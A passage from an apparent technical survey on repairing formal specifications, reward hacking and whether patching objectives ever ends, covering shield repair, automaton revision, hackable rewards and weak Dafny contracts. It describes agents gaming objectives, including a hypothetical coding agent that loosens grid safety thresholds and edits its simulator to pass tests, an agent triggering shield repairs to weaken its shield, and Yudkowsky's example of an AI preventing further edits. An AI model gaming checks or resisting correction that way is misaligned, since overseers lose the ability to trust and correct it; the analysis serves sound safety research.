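Assumptions can also fail without the agent causing the failure. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs the specification when an assumption fails. The specification defines a shield, a program that checks each action a learning agent proposes and replaces any that would break an invariant or lead to a state from which the agent has no winning strategy.

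One of their tests uses a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must run at the next step. If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion. The specification is realizable only because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The repair has five steps:

1. A monitor watches for violations of the assumptions. If methane and high water occur together, it pauses the agent and starts a repair.
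2. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed trace. In the mine, it can simply remove the broken assumption.
3. Spectra, a synthesis program, checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, they stay as they were.
4. Otherwise, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, and ILASP weakens the guarantees so that this counter-strategy no longer forces a violation. The two programs may have to repeat this several times.
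5. Spectra builds a new shield from the result.

The search tries weakenings close to the original first and accepts an empty guarantee only as a last resort. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, allows the observed trace and is nowhere stronger than the original. Repairing the guarantees can therefore only add exceptions, so it can admit behaviour that the designer had excluded.

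In the mine, the repaired guarantee requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. The opposite repair, which requires the pump to be off when there is methane and the water is not high, is just as small. Georgescu and colleagues justify their choice by assuming that pumping in methane is highly dangerous, but the formulas do not include this assumption.

The learning agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held, then were tested where it could fail. The reward was negative because it consisted of penalties for using electricity, switching the pump and high water. The table gives average results, which for the learning agents are taken over ten training runs.

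| Controller | Success in training | Success in test | Reward in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed strategy, original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed strategy, repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Learner, no shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Learner, unrepaired shield for both guarantees | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Learner, shield with repair | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
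| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |

The last two methods train the agent to respect constraints without a shield. Among the learners, only the one with the repairing shield complied in the test, and it earned far more than the fixed strategy that also complied. "Success" here means obeying the repaired guarantees, so the experiment shows that the system can enforce its repair. It doesn't show whether the system would choose a good repair without being told about explosions.

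The other test was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step underwater. In the test, it fell by two per step once it had dropped to 48 units out of 64. The shield built from the original specification had a success rate of 0, and the repairing shield had a success rate of 1. The repairing shield scored 58.8 on average, compared with 75.6 for a shield built in advance from the repaired specification. With five runs each, this difference is within the noise. The two methods without shields also avoided running out of oxygen but scored only about 20.

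The log of the Seaquest repair shows that after removing the assumption about oxygen, the program found the guarantees unrealizable and deleted two goals for rescuing divers. The success rate counts only whether the submarine kept its oxygen, so it doesn't reflect the designer's loss of these goals. The procedure also has no step for restoring them if oxygen consumption returns to normal.

An agent that would benefit from a weaker shield might learn to trigger repairs. In Seaquest, it would only have to stay underwater until its oxygen fell to 48. The agents in the experiment had trained with normal oxygen consumption, so they had no opportunity to learn this.

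### Counting deletions in an automaton

Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, exactly define a smallest repair. They consider a robot in a known environment where no path satisfies the task. The task is a specification automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts a trace if the machine can pass through a final state infinitely often while reading it. Each transition has a condition made of literals, which are propositions or their negations.

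A repair may only delete literals from existing transitions, so it can't add transitions, states or alternative conditions. The distance from the original is the number of deleted literals, counted separately for each transition.

In one example, a robot must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in turn, then return to area 1 without entering area 2 again. At high speed the robot cannot follow its path exactly, so the planner adds a safety margin around area 2, which blocks the way back. The program repairs the specification by deleting the requirement to visit area 4. This is one of three minimal repairs, but a user who sent the robot mainly to inspect area 4 would have given up something else.

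Kim and colleagues prove that the minimal revision problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is hard because a deletion counts only once, however often the robot later uses the changed transition. The path that needs the fewest deletions overall may therefore need more than the minimum to reach a point along the way. Their fast approximate method keeps only the smallest set of deletions it has found for each point, and they construct cases in which it deletes arbitrarily many literals when three would be enough.

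The approximate method did much better on random problems. At the largest size in the comparison, exhaustive search finished 137 of 200 problems within eight hours each, while the approximate method solved all 200 in under five seconds each. On problems of any size that exhaustive search finished, the approximate method deleted at most a third more literals than necessary.

Even an exact minimum can differ from what the user would give up. Suppose building work leaves the table with the vase in the only passage from the coffee machine to the office, so the robot can't get past without breaking it. The automaton has the states "no coffee yet", "coffee fetched" and "delivered", and "not *broken*" appears on every transition.

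If *broken* means that the vase is in pieces, it remains true after the fall. To allow the delivery, a program must delete "not *broken*" from three transitions: the one that keeps the robot in "coffee fetched", the one that leads to "delivered" and the one that keeps it there. Removing *office* from the transition to "delivered" is a single deletion, so the minimal repair lets the robot fetch the coffee and keep it.

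If *broken* is true only at the moment the vase falls, a single deletion allows the breakage, and the two repairs tie. The program may then let the vase break because of how the designer defined *broken*, regardless of how much the owner values the vase.

Repairs that only change numbers have a similar problem. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two cars that start at rest, one metre from a crossing. One accelerates at 2 m/s², and the controller must accelerate the other at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The cars must never both be within half a metre of the crossing, but the acceleration limits make this rule impossible to satisfy. Either lowering the minimum acceleration to about 0.67 m/s² or reducing the half-metre distance to 14 centimetres would solve the problem. Reducing the distance is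 the smaller numerical change, but it weakens the rule against collisions. Ghosh and colleagues limit which repairs their program may consider, to exclude vacuous and unreasonable ones, so someone has to decide what is reasonable.

### Searching for weaker goals

Software engineers were studying conflicting goals long before reinforcement learning researchers began repairing shields. In *ACoRe*, Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) introduced the first tool that automatically proposes ways to resolve conflicts between LTL goals. ACoRe takes the goals and a description of the situations in which they conflict, then generates variants of the goals by swapping operators and propositions or combining parts of different goals.

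ACoRe favours variants that are consistent and resolve many conflicts. It also measures their similarity to the original in two ways. One is edit distance, which depends on how much of the text has changed. The other is the estimated number of behaviours both versions allow, divided by the number at least one allows. With genetic search, ACoRe found a resolution for all 25 specifications in the study. Engineers had published their own repairs for eight of them, and ACoRe produced an equivalent or more general repair for three of those eight.

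The mine pump was one of these successes. Carvalho and colleagues report that ACoRe can generate both of the opposite repairs described above, which engineers had already published. Each repair adds one condition of the same length, so they score equally on edit distance, although one risks a flood and the other an explosion.

*Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (Andrew, 2025) weakens a goal one counterexample at a time. A solver looks for a case that the system allows but the goal forbids. The program adds this case to the goal with "or" and repeats the search until the goal holds. For example, a drone with four working rotors can land in high or low wind. After one rotor fails, the solver finds a case in which the drone can't land in high wind, and the weakened goal requires a landing in low wind but not in high wind.

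The designer can also specify a critical property, which the weakened goal must still imply. If the system cannot satisfy the critical property, the program reports failure and does not weaken the goal. In the drone example the critical property is "true", so it does not limit the weakening. The method so far handles only propositional logic, which has no operators for time.

### How a repair can readmit an exploit

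If some of the clauses are patches, automatic repair may undo them. The argument has four premises:

1. A repair program looks for a small change that makes the objective feasible again.
2. The specification contains the patches but not the reasons the designer added them.
3. The program therefore cannot give a patch extra weight for having blocked an exploit, and may weaken it if this is one of the smallest changes available.
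4. If the weakened patch allows the exploit again and the exploit still pays, the agent has the same reason to use it as before.

For example, once somebody has called the office robot during a meeting, no assumption that allows for the call can reconcile the robot's three rules, so one of them has to change. The program can add a condition to any of them, so that the robot ignores calls during meetings, beeps during meetings if someone has called, or enters silently during meetings. If it enters silently, people at meetings will trip over it again. If the program deletes the rule that requires beeping, as it deleted the rescue goals in Seaquest, the robot can save battery by always entering silently.

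Repairs may also be especially likely to affect patches. A patch excludes behaviour that the agent preferred, often because it was the easiest way to do the task. If the other ways become impossible, the excluded one may be the only one left, as with the vase in the passage. The shielding experiments do not test this prediction, because their specifications contained no patches for earlier exploits.

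In one documented case, a repair program removed a prohibition unnecessarily. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared communication channel. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but never while it is inactive. The specification assumed that the arbiter was always active. When a trace violated this assumption, an earlier repair method, on which the shielding system also builds, removed both the assumption and the rule against granting access while inactive.

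The program could have kept the rule by assuming that the arbiter always eventually becomes active again. The earlier method didn't search assumptions of this form, and it stopped at the first feasible repair. The new method searches more widely and found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees in its case studies. Better search removes some of the danger, but it can't help when the guarantees themselves conflict, as they do for the office robot.

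### Priorities and protected clauses

A designer can block the third premise by telling the program which clauses matter most. In Andrew's method, the designer could make "never break the vase" part of the critical property. Kim and colleagues mention an extension that gives propositions preference levels, where the program minimises either the sum of the levels it deletes or the highest one. Suppose the program must delete either the vase requirement, at level 5, or six minor requirements, each at level 1. Minimising the sum deletes the vase requirement, because the other six add up to 6. Minimising the highest level keeps it, but does not distinguish between deleting one minor requirement and deleting all six.

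Somebody has to assign these priorities and revise them with each new patch. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel argue that logic alone cannot rank two repairs if neither repair's guarantees imply the other's, so their method keeps both for a person to choose between. If a shield had paused a running agent, the agent would have to wait for that choice.

Protecting patches also leaves fewer possible repairs. If the designer protects both of the office robot's patches, the robot has to ignore calls during meetings. If the designer then protects the duty to answer calls, because a call might be an emergency, no repair is possible. If every patch were protected, each repair would have to remove part of the original task, and the agent would eventually do little except obey its prohibitions.

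A safeguard that takes less work is to store a trace of each exploit with the patch that excluded it. The program can then reject any repair that allows one of these traces, and the designer does not have to rank the clauses. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel mention constraints that identify undesirable behaviour as one kind of information that could help choose between repairs. But each trace records only one run. If the stored trace shows the robot entering silently on an ordinary afternoon, the program could still accept a repair that lets it enter silently during meetings.

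## Conditions under which repeated patching ends

Even if a designer's patches never contradict each other and no repair weakens any of them, the designer might still have to keep adding patches, because the agent may find another exploit after each one.

### The patch loop

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe how designers usually arrive at a reward function. They write a first version, train an agent, watch what it does and edit the reward to remove whatever encouraged the unwanted behaviour. The same loop applies to any formal objective:

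1. The agent looks for the behaviour that does best under the current objective.
2. The designer watches the agent and looks for exploits.
3. If the designer sees one, the designer patches the objective and the agent trains again.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that this process can eventually produce usable rewards, but they call it slow and ad hoc. Someone who says that the loop has converged could mean any of four things, and under most of them the office robot could still be misbehaving. (A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions.)

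| Meaning of "converged" | How the robot could still misbehave |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody is finding exploits | It breaks vases only in rooms without a camera |
| The policy has stopped changing | It breaks a vase every day, because the penalty is too small to make the detour worthwhile |
| The policy is no worse than a reference policy | It breaks one vase a week, and the robot it replaced broke two |
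| No exploit exists | Only through incompetence |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study an automated version of the loop. They prove, under strong assumptions, that an agent whose policy has stopped changing is no worse than the reference. The proof does not establish whether exploits remain.

### A case in which the loop must end

There is a simple case in which the loop continues until no exploit exists. Say that an unintended behaviour beats the intended one if the agent would choose it under the current objective, because it either earns more reward or satisfies the same formula with less effort. The argument needs these assumptions:

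- At the start, only n unintended behaviours beat the intended one.
- The agent always finds the best behaviour, and there are no ties.
- The designer notices every exploit that the agent uses.
- Each patch stops at least one behaviour from beating the intended one, and does not cause any other behaviour to beat it.

As long as some behaviour scores higher than the intended one, the agent's best choice is an exploit, which the designer notices and patches. Each patch reduces the number of higher-scoring behaviours by at least one. There are n of them at the start, so none remain after at most n patches, and the agent then does what the designer intended.

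Adding a conjunct to an LTL specification cannot create an exploit if the intended run satisfies the conjunct, because the new specification allows no trace that the old one ruled out. Changing a reward machine can create an exploit, for instance by lowering the reward for the intended behaviour along with the reward for the original exploit.

The bound is of little practical use because n can be very large. With five propositions and runs of ten steps, there are 2⁵⁰ possible traces, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If each patch excluded a single trace and the designer wrote one patch per second, excluding them all would take 36 million years. Most of these traces would not beat the intended behaviour, but the designer doesn't know in advance which ones do.

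A patch that targets a whole mechanism works much faster. If one of the five propositions is *broken*, the clause "always not *broken*" excludes all but one in 1,024 of the traces. But somebody has to recognise the mechanism. In *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. The designer forbids breaking white vases, so the robot breaks a blue one, and the list of patches grows to include black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggests that the agent should instead learn what the patches have in common. A commenter replies that this works only if the intended rule is simpler than the other rules that fit the patches. If people reward the agent by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be a simpler rule that fits the examples than the one they intended.

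Learning can greatly shorten the patching loop if the designer already knows which features matter. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an agent that carries out a series of tasks for a person. The person's general preferences are a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights between −1 and 1. Whenever the agent falls short of the best behaviour by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates what it should have done.

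The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) in d dimensions, one per feature, that contains all the weights it still considers possible, and it acts on the weights at the centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agent then fits a smaller one around what remains. With five features, the volume shrinks by at least 8 percent each time. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε) mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. For five features and a tolerance ε of 0.1, the limit is 269 mistakes.

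This formula does not depend on the number of possible behaviours, because the agent narrows down the preferences instead of ruling out exploits. But the guarantee fails if the person cares about vases and no feature refers to them, because the true preferences were never in the ellipsoid.

### Exploits that leave the same trace

It is sometimes logically impossible for a patch to remove an exploit and spare the intended behaviour. Suppose an exploit and an intended run produce the same trace. Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on its trace, so every formula over the current propositions is satisfied by both runs or by neither.

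The same is true of a reward machine that outputs numbers. The machine starts both runs in state q₀ and reads the same label in both at each step. If it is in the same state in both runs at some step, it moves to the same next state and gives the same reward. By induction, the two runs earn the same reward at every step. The argument doesn't cover the more general machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues allow, whose rewards can depend directly on the environment's state, because the designer then has information beyond the propositions.

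The office robot's original task already has this problem. The proposition *coffee* means only that the robot is at the coffee machine, so the robot can go to the machine and then to the office with an empty cup. A designer might require the robot to stay at the machine for five minutes, the time it takes to fill a cup, but the robot can wait that long without pressing the button. This produces the same trace as a real delivery, so no further patch over *coffee* and *office* will help.

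The designer has to add a proposition such as *full*, perhaps set by a scale under the cup. If the robot fills the cup with water, the trace is again identical to one in which it fills the cup with coffee. A sensor that tells coffee from water only half the time would still help, because it would lower the exploit's average reward, and a large enough penalty could deter the exploit.

### A patch that raises the harm

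The bound counts exploits and ignores how bad they are. Suppose that three behaviours satisfy the robot's objective and that the robot chooses the one with the lowest cost in time and battery:

| Behaviour | Cost to the robot | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended route | 10 | 0 |
| Exploit B: brush past the table and scratch it | 4 | 1 |
| Exploit C: go through the fire door and set off the alarm | 6 | 20 |

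The robot starts with B. When the designer forbids B, the robot switches to C, and the harm per run rises from 1 to 20. A second patch forbids C, and the robot takes the intended route. The loop ends after two patches, as the bound requires, but the robot's behavior between them was much worse than the original problem.

If the designer takes five runs to notice C, those runs cause 100 units of harm, as much as the unpatched robot would have caused in 100 runs. If nobody notices C, the designer would have done better to leave B alone. A designer who had searched for other low-effort runs at the start could have forbidden C before forbidding B.

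A patch that rewrites a rule instead of adding a constraint can also increase the number of exploits. A comment on Armstrong's *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, his program for designing fleets in a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders, and Eurisko used warships as the tenders. Damaged ships at the front then traded places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that the exchange took time. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

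### Whether the list of exploits is finite

For a fixed set of propositions and a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many traces. But the designer of the coffee task had to add the proposition *full*, and will probably have to add more. Over ten steps, each new proposition multiplies the number of possible traces by 1,024, so the list of traces can grow while the designer is working through it.

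McCarthy's qualification and ramification problems suggest that patching has no natural end. The first is that no list covers every condition under which "the robot is at the machine" implies that it is getting coffee. The second is that no list covers every effect a robot might have on its way there. Someone could check every state in Amarel's encoding of the river puzzle for loopholes, but not every state of a real river. Even if physics allows only finitely many behaviours in an office, nobody could write enough patches to cover them all.

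In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that a designer can usually patch a failure once somebody has identified it, but they worry that there are too many failures to exclude in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests.

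They prove a lower bound on the information an objective must contain about the designer's preferences if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

bits ≥ D / p

Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If p is small, any particular safe outcome is probably out of reach, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

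The bound is sometimes small. If p is one in a million and D compares a required level of 0.5 with a level of 0.01, the result is 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers by suggesting that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The theorem also assumes that the desirability of one outcome gives no information about the desirability of any other, although they extend it to outcomes that fall into known groups.

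More importantly for the patch loop, the theorem assumes that the objective contains no information about the actual environment beyond what the designer's preferences imply. A designer who patches observed exploits violates this assumption, because each exploit shows what is possible in the agent's environment. The loop may therefore need far fewer bits than an objective written in advance. However, failures must at least begin before the designer can correct them, and a blackout may be too harmful to justify the information gained.

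### A patch in CleaningGridWorld

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a patch in an environment small enough that every exploit can be listed. CleaningGridWorld has 25 cells, four of them dirty and one with a disposal bin. A robot can move, vacuum up dirt, drop it in the bin or cover it with a rug, and it can carry only one unit of dirt. A cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean, including covered ones. This count is the proxy reward on which the robot trains. The true reward is the number of units that reach the bin, which the robot never observes.

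The robot can cover dirt in one action but has to make a trip to deliver it. After 500 training episodes, it covered two units and delivered none, and the sensor read 23 out of a possible 24.

The patch imposes a penalty of 2 whenever the robot covers dirt, and another if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Osei calls the number of these events the cost and proves that proxy = true + cost, where "proxy" is the rise in the sensor's count over the episode. The identity holds because any dirt that the robot deals with has only three possible fates, and untouched dirt adds nothing:

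| Fate of a unit of dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost therefore equals the gap between the sensor's reading and what the robot has achieved, although nobody measures the true reward during training. If the robot could also tamper with the sensor, the table would need another row, and the identity would fail unless the designer added tampering to the cost. Osei also warns that the identity may not hold when one action can affect several units of dirt.

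After 800 episodes with the patch, the robot no longer covered any dirt, and the true reward rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. The sensor again read 23. Osei writes that the robot had also stopped abandoning dirt, but reports a cost of 1, which means it picked up one unit and never delivered it. The remaining unit stayed where it was. Osei also reports that the unpatched robot's sensor reading rose by 2, but a change from 20 to 23 is a rise of 3.

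Osei attributes the unfinished work to inefficient navigation. The penalty may also be too weak, since training uses a discount factor of 0.95. A robot that picks up dirt 14 steps before the end gains 1 immediately, while the later penalty is discounted to 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98. Carrying the dirt then earns slightly more than leaving it alone, though delivering it would earn more. The robot's input also doesn't include the time, so it cannot tell when the episode is about to end.

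The patch's share of the improvement is hard to determine because the patched robot also trained for 300 more episodes than the unpatched one. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the true reward fell back towards the unpatched level. Both robots trained on a single layout, and Osei makes no claim about others.

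The identity would give a firmer guarantee if the designer capped the cost at K, for example by stopping the episode, because the true reward could then never fall more than K below the proxy. Osei has not yet trained a robot this way. A robot that does nothing would satisfy the guarantee even with K = 0, so the proxy still has to reward cleaning.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Osei could list the exploits because she had built the environment around them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI, argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that new exploits should keep appearing in richer environments. If behaviour X scores best under an objective, similar behaviours probably score almost as well, for the same reasons. When the designer penalises X, the agent may switch to a similar behaviour that just escapes the penalty.

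His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. It starts by telling jokes and taking out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, and then a new drug that is not on their list. When they forbid it to administer any drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes capable enough to prevent further edits, and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

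During the quiet period, exploits still exist, but nobody is finding them. The bound of n patches has to include every behaviour that beats the intended one, even those the agent cannot yet discover. A loop that has ended for one agent can therefore start again when a more capable agent receives the same objective.

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem:

- The agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking one route leads it to others.
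- The domain is too rich for the designer to be sure of having described all the similar behaviours.
- The designer cannot define exactly what is valuable in that domain.

Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition. If a designer forbids the centre square, a complete search can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too large for a complete search, but its rules define winning exactly, so a designer does not have to keep patching a chess program's objective to specify which final positions are good.

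The argument gives reason to expect further patching, but it does not prove that every loop continues. The next-best behaviour after a patch may be the intended one, as it was for the agent in Pokémon Red.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that a system that maximises one thing minus a list of penalties looks doomed. He takes this as a reason not to build such systems, and expects sensible designers to avoid them. Yudkowsky replies that Christiano's preferred alternative, an agent that does what its overseer would approve of, will probably also turn out to maximise something over a rich space. They disagree about future designs, but both distrust the form that a patched formal objective has.

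A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that people do not need such patches. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break blue ones. This is McCarthy's point about a listener's background knowledge. An agent with similar knowledge might understand the intended rule, but if training rewards it only for satisfying the formula, that understanding gives it no reason to follow the rule.

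### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a reward could be completely safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a change which improves one reward makes the other worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

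Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the true reward and the proxy form an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gives more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

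Randomised policies make even the safer proxy hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and nothing else, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. The first earns 0.5 under both rewards. The second earns 0.4 under the proxy and 1.4 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so outside these two cases some small change in behaviour raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under one of the rewards does not avoid the problem.

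If "no exploit exists" meant "the pair is unhackable", patching could therefore succeed only by making the objective rank all policies exactly as the designer would. The bound above requires only that nothing scores higher than the intended behaviour. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.1 for the kitchen is hackable, but a robot that maximises it still cleans the whole house. Unhackability matters more for agents that do not reach the optimum, because further training could raise their proxy score while making their behaviour worse.

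Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. The definition counts a policy that does badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, although such a policy is often harmless. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes testing instead whether optimising a proxy leads to worse true reward than an existing base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible proxies, whereas repeated patching corrects one proxy at a time.

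Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies also helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies must not all differ along a single line. For example, if the policies differ only in how often they clean the attic, any two non-constant rewards rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders.

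*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the impossibility result to simulators. Even if the reward is correct, a simulator that does not rank all policies as the real environment does will generally rank some pair in the opposite order. A finite set of policies also no longer guarantees a safe alternative. A designer who patches the objective in simulation until no exploit remains there may still find exploits after deployment.

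### Forbidding every unlisted effect

Arbital concludes that designers should list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. In LTL, a designer could use the clause "always (p if and only if next p)" to freeze every proposition p that is not on a list of permitted effects. The robot would then have to leave the vase alone even if nobody had thought to forbid breaking it. This works only if there is a proposition for the vase.

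The rule also blocks useful actions. A robot fetching coffee opens doors, uses water and warms the machine, and the designer has to permit each of these. If a colleague moves a chair, the clause about the chair is violated even though the robot didn't move it, so the designer has to distinguish the robot's effects from everyone else's.

This starts a second loop, in which the designer discovers blocked actions instead of exploits. The second loop is safer, because a robot that stands still does little damage and people soon notice that it hasn't made the coffee. But the useful effects of an action are as hard to list as the harmful ones, so there is no general reason to expect this loop to end sooner. Each permission the designer adds is also an exception that can allow new exploits.

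*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a model in which the benefit and the drawback are easy to calculate. A recommendation system affects four things that its designer values: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The designer's utility is their sum, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. Suppose also that the system's objective includes only revenue and quality.

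| Outcome | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Maximise revenue and quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with everything else frozen | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Freezing the unmentioned values prevents the drop from 16 to 14.1, but it also prevents the rise from 16 to 20, which requires some reduction in diversity and well-being.

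Repeated revision can recover that gain. In the first round, the designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus diversity and freezes the other two values.Revenue and diversity both move to 5, and the utility rises to 18. In the second round, the designer does the same with quality and well-being, and the utility reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best outcome if the utility and constraint functions are smooth and suitably curved. In each round, the objective includes the values that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they require.

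This loop of revisions provably ends well, but only if the designer knows all four values and how to trade them off. The system must also be able to hold constant the values that the objective does not mention, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult when those values are numerous and unknown.

An alternative is to penalise the agent for certain changes without forbidding them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) discusses one such method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Its inventors hoped that an agent which stays able to pursue other goals would do less lasting damage before the designer corrects its objective.

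### Easy patches without an end

How easy patches are to write is logically independent of whether patching ends. Suppose someone brings a new vase to the office every week and puts it on the robot's shortest route. The objective has a separate proposition for each vase, so every patch is a single conjunct, "always not *broken*ₖ" for the k-th vase. This is about as easy as a patch can be, but a new one is needed every week. If the propositions were merged into one, the labelling function would need updating every week instead.

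The patrolling robot shows the reverse. Suppose that its only exploits are entering rooms during fire alarms, on wet floors and during private meetings, and that the designer insists on a single reward machine. The three patches enlarge the machine from 4 states to 33, and each requires reworking transitions throughout the machine, but no exploit is left after the third. If a new kind of warning appeared every month, the work would be both laborious and endless.

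## Weak contracts in programs checked by a verifier

A program contract is a formal objective for a piece of code. Its precondition is what must be true of the input before the code runs, and its postcondition is what must be true of the result. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the postcondition on every input that satisfies the precondition, whereas a test checks only one input at a time.

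Much of the research uses Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. Preconditions in Dafny start with the word "requires" and postconditions with "ensures". The verifier turns the code and its contract into logical statements and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver sometimes fails to prove a true statement, but it is built never to accept a false one.

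The office robot's formula relied on a sensor to decide whether *broken* was true. A Dafny contract avoids this one weakness because it defines terms such as "sorted" in the same language as the program. If a verified program does something the designer did not want, the designer should look for the fault in the contract.

### A sorting contract that an empty list satisfies

Suppose a designer wants a method that takes a list of integers a and returns the sorted list b. The contract has no precondition, and its postcondition is

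for all positions i < j in b, b[i] ≤ b[j].

A method that always returns the empty list passes the verifier, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A method that always returns [1, 2, 3] passes too.

The designer patches the contract with a second postcondition, "b has the same elements as a". This clause has to count repetitions, because if it only compared sets, the method could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Dafny has multisets, which record how often each element occurs, so the designer can write "multiset(b) = multiset(a)". With both clauses, the contract permits only the correct output for each input.

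The patch is additive and one line long. It doesn't limit the running time, so a method that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one also passes. If the designer reuses the contract to sort customer records by surname, it again permits several outputs, because two customers called Smith can come in either order.

*SpecAgent* (2026) includes an automatic check for this kind of gap. The check calls a method twice on the same input and uses the verifier to try to prove, from the contract alone, that the two results are equal. The proof fails for the original sorting contract and should succeed for the patched one. A contract can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, "b is empty" determines the result uniquely but is not a correct contract for sorting.

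Adding a postcondition ("ensures") to a contract constrains the program further, but adding a precondition ("requires") creates an exception by excusing the program from more inputs. The precondition "requires false" excuses it from all inputs, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction.

### Training a model on weak contracts

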